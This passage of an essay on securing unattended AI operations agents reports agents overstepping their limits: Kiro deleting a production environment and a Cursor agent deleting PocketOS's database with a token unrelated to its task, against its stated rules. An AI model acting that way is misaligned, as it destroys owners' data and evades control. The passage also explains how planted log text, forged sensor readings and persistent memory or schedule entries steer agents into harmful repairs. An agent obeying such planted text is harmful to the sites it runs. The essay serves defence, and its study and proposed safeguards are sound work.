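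Dragos thought attackers would find it difficult to cause physical damage because they would need more detailed knowledge of the plant than they could probably steal over a network. AI operation may make that knowledge easier to steal. Joo and Kim gave their agents a text of about 45,000 characters that described the sensors and their known faults, the links between machines, and the operating limits. An intruder who copied such a text would learn a great deal about the plant, though not necessarily how its safety controllers worked.

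The data centre's thermostat should have no incoming network connection. It can send its readings to the agent through a one-way link, and changing its limits should require a key and a visit to the building. This is inconvenient for a technician who has to drive there to change 30 °C to 31 °C, but it prevents an intruder from changing the limits remotely.

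## Can an attacker steer the agent through logs and sensors?

Even at a site with a locked thermostat, the operations agent uses logs and sensor readings to decide which repairs to make. On the example night, the attacker needed a customer's account to file the false maintenance notice, but an attacker can often write to a log without an account. Web applications commonly record failed requests so that engineers can investigate them, and these records tend to include text that the visitor chose, such as the address of a page that does not exist.

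This is a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary access controls, because an outsider can write to a log this way without logging in. If that outsider can influence the agent's repairs, the company's protection depends on which repairs it lets the agent make.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The attacker first finds out, from the outside, what software the target runs. They then write a short, plausible but false explanation of a fault and a repair that would make sense if the explanation were true. Next they send requests that are bound to fail, with this text in the parts that applications tend to log. The errors may also set off an alarm that starts the agent. While looking for the cause, the agent finds the planted explanation, which fits the errors. It then recommends or makes the repair, which opens the weakness the attacker wanted.

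The agent is still trying to fix the fault, but the attacker's text supplies a wrong answer that looks easy. A typical prompt injection would instead instruct the agent to abandon its task.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, posted in 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026) presents AIOpsDoom, a tool that automates this attack. The tool lists an application's public pages and interfaces and sends malformed requests to each. It needs no privileged access and no knowledge of the agent or its model. In one demonstration, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the attacker's text.

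The tests used a simulated social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The agents used two designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a software source under the attacker's control, returning a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. There were five runs of each combination, 180 in total.

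The attack succeeded in about 90% of runs. The rate was 96% against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1, which was more likely to detect that the log entries looked broken. The hotel service was the hardest target, at 82%, because the attacker's text reached the agent only inside web addresses, where the encoding garbled it. A run counted as a success if the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's, so these figures measure the agents' decisions, not completed break-ins. Another language model judged the matches, and a manual check of 20 runs found no errors.

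The attack also worked without an alarm. In a further test, the agent started on a schedule with no fault reported, as the data centre's agent does every 30 minutes, and the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against the stronger agent design running GPT-4.1.

Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2, which screen text for prompt injection, missed every malicious entry, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15%. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the text in those entries with ten standard injection phrases, no attack worked, and the agent identified the entries as malicious in more than half of the runs. A test that uses only standard phrases would therefore make such an agent look much safer than it is.

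Attackers can also steer an agent through a commercial monitoring service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet Security sent fake error reports through Sentry, a service that collects errors from applications. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with a key that websites publish in their own pages. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent treated the fake report as guidance and ran the attacker's code. Tenet, which sells AI security, says the attack worked 85% of the time in controlled tests against more than 100 organisations. A developer had started each agent by hand. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and blocked one string instead.

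### Tests on models from 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, but *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to investigate a problem in cloud logs and build records. Some of these contained a planted command presented as the documented fix. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. The table gives the results when the instructions allowed the model to fix what it found.

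| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command with harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
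| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The models differed very widely, so a company's choice of model matters a great deal. But recognising an attack did not always stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials and never issued the planted command, yet in 19.4% it issued some other dangerous command of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often with harmless logs (last column), which complicates the comparison. Some of those logs described completed repairs, and a model that repeats old repairs is a problem even without an attacker.

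Sonnet's zero is encouraging but rests on 160 trials, and Shah's 95% confidence interval extends to 2.3%. If that were the true rate and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried once a night for 30 nights would succeed at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 0.50

Shah also wrote the planted texts by hand and did not adapt them to each model's defences, which a determined attacker would do. In one run of *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that hides instructions in files and command output, Sonnet 4.6 found a planted request for remote access and refused it. That agrees with Shah's result, but it is only one run. Neither Shah nor Pasquini and colleagues tested the flagship models released in the second half of 2026, so the success rates they reported could be too high or too low for an agent in use now.

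### Taking the attacker's words out of the log

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. It relies on an application's log entries mostly following fixed patterns, with gaps for details such as a user name.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender attacks the application with a harmless marker word and searches the telemetry for it. An outsider can write text wherever the marker appears. A language model then drafts a pattern for each such entry, and software checks that the pattern works. Once the agent is running, the software replaces the outsider's text with a neutral name such as "User#12", though human operators can still read the original. The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused forty errors.

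With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. To test whether the shield made an agent worse at diagnosing ordinary faults, Pasquini and colleagues ran one three times on each of 12 such faults. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. But these faults were wrong network ports and missing database users, which an agent can diagnose without reading what visitors typed. A fault that only one strange input triggers would be harder to find once the shield had hidden that input.

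The defence also works only on openings the defender has found. A software update can add a new log message, so the company would have to repeat the search after each release. Some messages also have no regular structure for a pattern to match. AIOpsShield doesn't protect against a malicious tool, and it leaves real symptoms in place, so an attacker can still cause a flood of real errors and hope that the agent reacts badly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no defence that did well on all four of coverage, cost, scale and resistance to attack. Sanitising telemetry fits that pattern because it protects well against one route of attack but covers few others.

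### False readings from physical sensors

A temperature reading is a number, so it cannot contain an instruction, but a false reading can still mislead the agent about the temperature in the hall. An attacker could reproduce the faulty sensor's 8 °C error by changing the reading on its way to the controller or by cooling the sensor. This usually requires access to the building or the control network, so far fewer people can do it than can send a malicious web request. Pasquini and colleagues tested logs, metrics and traces but no physical sensors, so their 90% figure does not measure how often this would work.

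A simple range check would reject a reading of −40 °C but accept 24 °C when the true value is 32 °C. An attacker could also get past a limit on sudden changes by lowering the reading by 0.1 °C every ten minutes. The error would reach 8 °C after 13 hours and 20 minutes, within the site's 14-hour night.

Physics gives a better check. Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, and the air has to carry it away:

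P = ṁ c (T_out − T_in)

P is the servers' power, ṁ is the mass of air passing through them each second, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree (about 1 kJ), and the two temperatures are those of the air leaving and entering the servers. With 100 kW of power and 10 kg of air a second, the air should leave 10 °C warmer than it entered. Suppose it enters at 22 °C and leaves at 32 °C, but the false reading for the outgoing air is 24 °C. That apparent rise of 2 °C implies only 20 kW of heat, which contradicts the power meter's reading of 100 kW.

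An attacker who can change both temperature readings can lower each by 8 °C. The difference is then still 10 °C, and the check passes. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved a general version of this for power grids in 2009. Operators estimate a grid's state x from measurements z = Hx + e, where H describes how the grid links the two and e is measurement noise. They look for bad data by checking whether the measurements fit the estimate. An attacker who adds Hc to the measurements produces:

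z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The new measurements fit the false state x + c exactly as well as the old ones fitted x, so the check does not detect the change. The attacker must know H and control every meter whose reading has to change. Any real check must also allow some error because sensors are imprecise, and an attacker can keep a false reading just within that tolerance indefinitely.

With three redundant sensors, the controller can use the middle reading, so one false reading cannot pull the result outside the range of the two genuine ones. This protection fails if the attacker controls two of the sensors or a network device that all three report through.

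If the servers' internal temperatures reach the monitor over a different network, an attacker has to break into both networks and make the false readings agree. However, a chip's temperature also depends on its workload, so a small error in the hall reading may not stand out. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events that a source sent with those that the analysis software received. This exposes tampering in transit but would miss an ice pack placed on a sensor, because the software receives the same false value that the sensor sent.

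### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known case of false readings is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. According to Ralph Langner, a control-systems engineer who analysed its code, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the equipment, so both the control-room operators and their alarm software received normal readings.

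Recorded readings are hard to catch because they were once true. They stay within range and agree with one another, and they satisfy the heat equation as long as the load hasn't changed. One countermeasure is to make a small change at an unpredictable moment and see whether the readings respond, because a recording won't. This works poorly on slow equipment. In the Korean air-handling plant that Joo and Kim tested, a half-degree change in the set-point would have moved the temperature by only about 0.14 °C after an hour, which a sensor could easily miss. An attacker who understands the plant could also simulate the expected response.

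Stuxnet's attackers knew their target in detail and controlled the machines that ran it. The attack is evidence that skilled intruders can deceive both operators and software, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could do to a data centre. It also weakens the assumption that a person watching the screen would have noticed the deception.

### What this means for the four views

Access controls are enough for an agent that can only read, because it can't install anything even if it is deceived, but they are not enough for an agent that repairs software on the public internet. The company could forbid the agent to add software sources, but an attacker could still trick it into returning a service to an earlier version. That is one of the most common repairs, and it was the attacker's most successful choice in tests by Pasquini and colleagues, at 93%. The company would need a narrower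 permission, such as one that allows only versions staff have approved.

An action gate can stop the attack if it can distinguish which words in a log came from outside. If it treats everything from the company's own log server as trusted, it will let the repair through. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which one planted line defeated a naive check that relied on the text's own claims about its origin. The gate therefore needs source tags that cannot be forged from within the text. Sanitising the log before the agent reads it would let the gate allow more repairs, because the agent would not have read an outsider's words. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of commands would prevent it from adding a new software source, but not from performing a harmful restart. None of these defences would detect a false temperature reading from a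 trusted sensor.

A monitor that treats the agent as a possible insider threat can also be misled if it reads the same poisoned log. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in synthetic attack records and asked GPT-4o mini, a small older model, to assess them. False claims of authority made it label 68% of the attacks harmless. When it wrote summaries, fake formatting led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. Their strongest defence reduced the planted text's average success rate across all the tests from 26.6% to 11.8%. A monitor that reads only commands and separate measurements could still flag an unfamiliar software source.

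Human approval is less reliable here than it sounds. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents' false diagnoses often included true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer woken at 03:00 would see a convincing report. Showing the original log entry with the visitor's words marked would help. The independent thermostat is a better defence against false temperatures, but no comparably simple device can tell whether a server is running the right software.

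### A test that would settle it

We don't yet know whether current models, protected only by ordinary access controls, can resist an attacker who adapts. A useful test would run them unattended on a live system for many nights. The attacker would have access only to the public interface and could revise the text sent through it after each failure. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for repair agents, already has some of the features this test needs. It creates real defects for the agent to diagnose, hides the machinery that causes them, and scores a repair by the system's actual state rather than its alarms.

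The researchers would run the same nights with access controls alone, with sanitised logs and with an action gate, and count the harmful changes and the genuine faults repaired. In a second part, they would falsify one sensor, then several consistent ones, on a cooling plant with working safety limits. If access controls alone kept harmful changes near zero over thousands of adaptive attempts, sanitising and gating would be hard to justify for this threat. If either made a large difference without preventing many repairs, companies would have a strong reason to require it before leaving an agent alone with a system that strangers can write to.

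## Do planted instructions keep acting after the attacker has left?

An attacker who gets a false explanation into a log may need to deceive the agent only once, because the agent can save what it reads. On the example night, the customer files one ticket at 18:00 and does nothing more, yet the agent raises the set-point nine hours later. If the agent also saved the instruction as a nightly job, it could raise the set-point again the next night.

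Restarting the agent every evening would be a simple defence if planted instructions usually faded within a session or two. If they persist, the company has to repair the agent's files after an attack and control what the agent may save.

### Where an agent can store an instruction

Maloyan and Namiot, who designed the provenance gate, call this kind of delayed attack a "sleeper channel". They classify these attacks partly by where the instruction sits when it takes effect. The table illustrates their five categories with data-centre examples.

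| Storage | Example at the data centre | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the current session | The ticket's text, still in the conversation | The agent's next step |
| Long-term memory | A note that temperature alarms at 03:00 are expected | An alarm that leads the agent to load the note |
| Skill | A saved "calibration" procedure that raises the set-point | A later task for which the agent uses the procedure |
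| File | An extra line in a start-up script | Another program, or a technician who logs in |
| Schedule | A job for 03:00 | A timer |

They also classify attacks by how far the effect is from the point of entry. In the nearest case, the agent acts in the same session and through the same channel. In more distant cases, it acts in a later session, through a different channel or on one of the owner's contacts, or another program carries out the action. The false maintenance notice enters through the ticket system and takes effect through the cooling controls, so somebody investigating the heat at 08:00 would have little reason to read a ticket about slow storage.

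An instruction can also move from one kind of storage to another, as in the health-check attack, where a memory note later became a scheduled job. Maloyan and Namiot credit earlier research with covering two of the 25 combinations of storage and distance: ordinary prompt injection, and poisoned memory that takes effect in a later session. They rule out five as impossible, illustrate four with scenarios and leave the rest aside. The scheme helps defenders know where to look, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is to work.

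### How CarryoverBench separates planting from triggering

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured those odds for memory and schedules in *After the Attacker Leaves*. Their benchmark, CarryoverBench, has 12 scenarios from a personal assistant's work, such as managing email, booking travel and reviewing code. Of its 101 attack tasks, 35 are meant to take effect at once and serve as a comparison. In another 30, the attacker tries to plant a scheduled task, and in the remaining 36, a note in long-term memory.

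The agent first reads an email, web page or document containing the attacker's instruction while doing an ordinary job. If it writes the instruction to its own files, Xu and colleagues start a fresh agent five times with the same files and no chat history. For a scheduled task, they give the fresh agent only the standard heartbeat prompt. For a memory note, they give it an ordinary request on the same subject that does not mention memory.

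Xu and colleagues scored the results with fixed rules that look for signs such as the attacker's address in the recipient field of a message. They did not use a language model as the judge because the planted text might deceive it too. The rules can miss an attack if the agent rewrites the address, so the scores may be too low.

In one task, an email that appears to come from a colleague claims that a recurring job has disappeared from the agent's checklist and asks the agent to restore it. GLM-5 added the job. At its next wake-up, it sent a colleague a message containing the attacker's link, then gave the fixed "nothing to report" reply that OpenClaw normally suppresses. GPT-5.4 left the request for the owner to review, because granting it would have meant setting up an automatic job based only on an email.

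### What the agents stored and what they did later

Each model faced 30 scheduled tasks and 36 memory tasks. The table shows the number of tasks in which the agent stored the instruction and the number in which it later acted on it.

| Model | Scheduled: stored | Scheduled: acted in round 1 | Scheduled: acted in round 5 | Memory: stored | Memory: acted in round 1 | Memory: acted in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
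| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

The share of scheduled tasks that the models stored ranged from 3.3% for GPT-5.4 to 93.3% for Qwen3, but the models differed much less in whether they later acted on the tasks they had stored. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 acted at least once on every scheduled task they had stored, and Qwen3 acted on 25 of 28. GPT-5.4 had stored only one scheduled task and Sonnet 4.6 only three, so these two results are weak evidence by themselves.

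Xu and colleagues report no steady decay over the five rounds. Three models slipped slightly on scheduled tasks (Gemini, for example, went from 17 to 15), but changes this small could easily be chance. There is also good reason to expect the instructions to keep working, since each fresh agent reads the same unchanged file and so receives almost the same input. But five wake-ups at half-hour intervals cover only two and a half hours, a short period from which to predict a month.

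GLM-5's results suggest that the absence of a user can make a model more likely to act on planted instructions. In the memory tasks, it often checked with the user instead of sending data to an unfamiliar address, and it acted on only 4 of the 9 instructions it had stored. In the scheduled runs, where there was no user to check with, it acted on all 12.

Memory notes also had a narrower effect than schedules. In a separate test with GLM-5 and Qwen3, planted notes took effect in 20 of 34 cases when the user repeated the original request, and in the same number when the user reworded it. They never took effect when the user asked for something else, even on the same subject. This limit is probably less reassuring for an operations agent, which answers the same few alarms repeatedly, than for a personal assistant, whose owner asks for many different things.

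All of these tests ran in a light test harness, an open-source agent called Nanobot with simulated tools, not on live infrastructure. Nanobot's standing prompts include instructions to carry out scheduled tasks exactly as written and to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. The near-certain triggering is therefore partly due to these prompts, and different ones might make it less likely.

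### From one exposure to a month of wake-ups

A delayed attack succeeds only if the agent stores the instruction and later acts on it:

P(success) = P(plant) × P(trigger | plant)

For Qwen3's scheduled tasks, the probability that an instruction is planted and later triggers is 28/30 × 25/28 = 25/30, or about 83%. For GPT-5.4 it is 1/30 × 1, or 3.3%. Almost all of the difference comes from planting, because the probability that a planted instruction triggers is close to 1 for both models.

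The formula counts an attack as one success however often the agent repeats it. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes wakes 1,440 times in 30 days, and an instruction that applies to every wake-up could take effect each time. At the data centre, 840 of those wake-ups would fall in the hours when nobody is on duty. A daily job set for 03:00 would run 30 times over the same period.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each exposure had a 3.3% chance of planting an instruction, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 exposures would be:

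1 − (1 − 0.033)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.81

CarryoverBench does not test that independence, and there are reasons to doubt it. Xu and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so sending one text 50 times might produce the same result 50 times. The 3.3% could mean that one of the 30 texts nearly always works on GPT-5.4 and the other 29 never do, in which case the attacker's success depends on finding the right text. With only 30 tasks, the 3.3% also has a confidence interval of 0 to about 11%.

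### Why written warnings helped mainly at planting

Xu and colleagues tried three defences that reach the model as text, testing them on Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3. One put general principles in the system prompt, including a rule that the agent should change its stored files only when the user asks. It cut the number of scheduled instructions that GLM-5 stored from 12 to 1, and Sonnet's from 3 to none. But Sonnet's score on legitimate work fell from 87.9% to 78.6%, and the number of malicious memory notes that Qwen3 stored rose from 24 to 30.

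In another defence, the software wrapped the stored files in a notice that they were untrusted and that the agent should treat them as data. With the notice, Sonnet stored instructions in 3.0% of all delayed attacks, down from 16.7%, and Qwen3 in 56.1%, down from 78.8%. But Qwen3 acted on about 90% of the instructions that reached the schedule, with or without the notice. GLM-5 seemed to improve, acting on 5 of 8, but Xu and colleagues found a similar deviation when they reran the test without the notice, so they attributed the change to chance.

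The remaining defence was a prompt stating that the agents could inspect, edit or delete their stored entries. No agent edited or deleted any entries in the five later rounds. This may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the same prompt also stated that the files' contents "should be followed". A prompt that asked the agent to justify each entry before acting on it would be a fairer test.

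The timing makes sense given the information available to the model at each stage. While reading an email, the model can compare the email's instructions with the user's request and detect that the user never asked for a recurring job. At the next wake-up, the job appears in the model's own checklist alongside legitimate ones, with nothing to connect it to the email. A general warning does not identify the bad entry, and following the warning fully would mean ignoring the legitimate entries too.

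The software around the agent can affect how often attacks succeed. When Xu and colleagues repeated the memory tasks on Hermes, a fuller open-source runtime, the attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3, from 22.2% to 5.6% for Sonnet, from 11.1% to 8.3% for GLM-5 and from 8.3% to 2.8% for GPT-5.4. Hermes's scanner recognised none of the 89 malicious files and its memory review never deleted an entry, so its own protections do not explain the drop. Xu and colleagues think the wider range of tools led the better-trained models to handle the hidden instructions more cautiously.

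On Hermes, Qwen3 also acted on fewer of the planted notes over time, from 67% in the first session after they were planted to 25% in the second. The notes were still in place, but Qwen3 found its own earlier output and concluded that the work was done. Xu and colleagues did not test Hermes's scheduler, which starts a fresh agent for each job and works differently from Nanobot's heartbeat.

### Why other studies report more planting

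Other experiments from 2026 make GPT-5.4's low numbers in CarryoverBench less reassuring. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants store false memories about their users. They compared a simple fake user review with text that one language model had repeatedly revised in response to another's criticism. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write emails that make an agent store false memories without mentioning it. In *PLANT, PERSIST, TRIGGER*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,896 test cases, mostly with simulated tools, to compare instructions stored in session context, memory and skills.

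All four studies tested GPT-5.4, but they counted different things.

| Study | Result for GPT-5.4 | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 8.3% | The agent stores the attacker's instruction in memory |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 3.0% with simple text, 97.0% with optimised text | The agent stores a false memory intended to change its later actions |
| Li and colleagues | 35.2% | The agent carries out an instruction planted through memory |
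| Zhang and colleagues | 0% with hand-written text, 87.5% with optimised text | In a background run, the agent stores a false memory without revealing it, and later behaves accordingly |

The rows are not directly comparable, but the large gap within two of them suggests that a model that rejects nearly every simple attempt may still accept nearly every carefully prepared one. CarryoverBench's attacks mostly used plain language and structured notes, so its planting rates are better read as estimates of the danger from an unprepared attacker. If an attacker has optimised the text beforehand, one exposure may be enough, so the calculation with 50 exposures becomes largely irrelevant.

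Sonnet 4.6's resistance varied across these tests. Pulipaka and colleagues got it to store memories meant to influence its actions in only 6.5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 71.4% of background runs and 48.2% of user-started runs. Their test somewhat favours the attacker at the later stage, because they had discarded 92 of 200 candidate cases after checking which false memories would affect GPT-5.4 once stored.

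When Zhang and colleagues had the user ask GPT-5.4 what it had checked and done, the complete attack succeeded in 1.8% of runs instead of 75.0%. The agent still stored the false memory 67.9% of the time, but its answer usually revealed this. An unstaffed site could require the same report after every run, but this would help only if a person or another program read the report before the next run.

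The studies also disagree about which stage protects the defender more. In CarryoverBench, planting is the attacker's main obstacle. In *MemSecBench* (2026), which ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software, the main obstacle comes after planting. On average, 84.2% of cases passed both checks on storage, but only 50.3% completed the attack, mainly because the agent recalled the planted content but did not use it in its decisions. Scheduled tasks probably explain part of the disagreement, because a heartbeat prompt instructs the agent to carry out whatever is on the list, whereas a memory note has an effect only if the agent finds it relevant.

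A failed attack may also succeed later. Li and colleagues took cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had updated its memory without carrying out the planted instruction, and gave it another chance in a fresh session. The cumulative success rate rose from 41.0% to 85.6% without any new input from the attacker. They also varied the delay for attacks that store false information, such as the wrong product number for an item the user later wants to delete. Over up to 20 interactions, success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the false information was in the session context, which restarting the agent would clear, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill, which would remain after a restart.

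Li and colleagues repeated part of the work in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. Attacks succeeded in about 40% of 150 cases for each of two models. This setup resembles operations work more than a simulated inbox does, but it still differs from a live data centre.

An attacker may not need to plant an instruction. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* also studied ordinary misinformation, and in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had OpenClaw agents browse a simulated social network during their background runs. The agents' routine saving moved up to 91% of false claims into long-term memory, and the claims influenced later sessions at rates of up to 76%. The tests used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. At the data centre, a false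 but plausible statement that a certain sensor always reads high could do as much damage as an order to ignore that sensor, and a filter that looks for orders would miss the statement.

### Expiry dates and a holding area for new jobs

A job with an expiry date stops even if nobody discovers it. With a one-day limit, an instruction that applies to every wake-up could take effect 48 times instead of 1,440. The surrounding software has to set the date, and only staff should be able to extend it, because an agent that believes a job is legitimate will probably renew it. But the job on the example night takes only nine hours, so a one-day limit would not prevent it.

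Xu and colleagues suggest quarantining what an agent writes to its persistent state. The data centre could hold every job and standing note that the agent creates after 18:00 until a technician accepts it in the morning, and the set-point would then stay where it was at 03:00. This is ordinary access control applied to the agent's own files, and it works whether or not anything detects the attack. However, it prevents the agent from scheduling its own follow-ups overnight, such as rechecking a repaired disk after two hours. The company could exempt jobs that only read data, since they cannot change the cooling or restart a server.

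Letting a model judge each entry would restrict the agent less, but it is a weaker defence. Li and colleagues tested a monitoring model that checked incoming text and blocked memory and skill updates it considered unsafe. Across four models, the attack success rate fell from 31.8% to 16.4%, which is probably still too high for a system left unattended overnight.

### Finding the bad entry

Somebody who reviews the agent's files each morning has to recognise a malicious entry among legitimate ones, and "calibrate the hall sensor at 03:00" looks perfectly normal. The reviewer needs to see who supplied each entry and when. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, gives some evidence for this. Its developers put 30 malicious entries into a memory store and scored different ways of cleaning it:

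score = [2EU / (E + U)] × R

E is the share of malicious entries removed, U is the share of useful entries kept, and R measures how well the store prevents malicious entries from returning. The score is zero if nothing is deleted, because E is zero, or if everything is deleted, because U is zero. A method that removes 90% of the bad entries, keeps 60% of the good ones and lets none return scores 0.72. Content-based detectors scored only 0.036 because they look for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible false statements. Records of where entries came from helped recovery most. The format's developers also designed the test, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

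Deleting the right entry works. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the known malicious entry from what the model received reduced the poisoned behaviour to below 3% at every level of difficulty. Explicitly correcting the agent in conversation is not a substitute, because the malicious entry stays in storage and the agent can relapse when it retrieves the entry for a later task, as *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes.

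Repairing a poisoned memory can also destroy legitimate memories. Among the cases in *MemSecBench* where an attack had poisoned the memory, the repair removed the malicious content in 86.3%, but only 62.5% also passed the check that the legitimate memories had survived. An operations agent might lose the note that a contractor has disconnected a pump, for example, and then make a dangerous decision with no attacker involved.

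### Rebuilding from a clean copy

The instruction may have spread beyond the entry the attacker planted. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that traces can remain in summaries, plans and cached working state after somebody deletes the original record. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent carries out a malicious action, nobody objects, and the agent saves it as a successful example. The paper proposes a method that selectively weakens poisoned memories, but a company that has just lost control of its cooling may prefer to reset the agent's entire state.

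To remove a planted instruction, staff first stop the timer that starts the agent and cancel the agent's credentials, because otherwise it may run again and rewrite the instruction. Next they save a copy of the agent's files as evidence. Then they restore its memory, skills, checklist and scheduled jobs together from a copy made before the attack, and start a new session so that the old conversation does not return. They also have to check the machines the agent could reach, because restoring the agent's own files would not remove a line it had added to a start-up script on one of them.

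Choosing which backup to restore is the hardest part. At the data centre the damage begins at 03:00, so a technician might reasonably restore the backup from 20:00, which already contains the job. The company has to go back to before 18:00, and it can know this only if a record connects the job to the ticket. If a skill lay unused for three weeks, a company that keeps two weeks of backups would have no clean one. It would need a separate baseline that staff have reviewed and signed, stored where the agent cannot write. Technicians would then add back the later notes one at a time, starting with those they wrote themselves.

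## Do agents cause damage without an attacker?

Restoring an agent from a clean copy removes an attacker's instructions, but the agent can still delete the wrong database by accident. If agents cause harm in ways that a company's usual precautions against software faults do not cover, it would be a mistake for the company to treat such accidents as ordinary faults and limit its threat model to outside adversaries.

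### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters two months later, after the Financial Times had linked it to an AI agent.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee described at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening,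 and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon instead blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account receives). It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It calls the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere within Amazon.

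The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Both describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The accounts differ mainly over whether to blame the permissions or the agent's use of them. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has kept its review of the outage internal. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the engineer asked Kiro to do or whether anyone was watching.

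### The deletion at PocketOS

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database is better documented, because the customer and the cloud provider both published accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. A single command took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups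 stored on the same volume. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old, and the next morning the car-rental companies that used it had no record of who was coming to collect a vehicle.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the command. The token's permissions and the location of the backups are stronger evidence.

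The rule that the agent quoted also did not cover deleting a volume through Railway's programming interface. It prohibited destructive git commands, which change a code repository.

Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the interface carried out the request as it would for any program with a valid token. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, but the interface carried them out immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the delay to deletions made through the interface.

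Such a delay protects an unstaffed site only if it lasts longer than the staff are away. A technician who arrives at 08:00 could reverse a deletion made at 01:00. If nobody checks the site between Friday at 18:00 and Monday at 08:00, the delay needs to be at least 62 hours.

### Two weeks of agents in a laboratory

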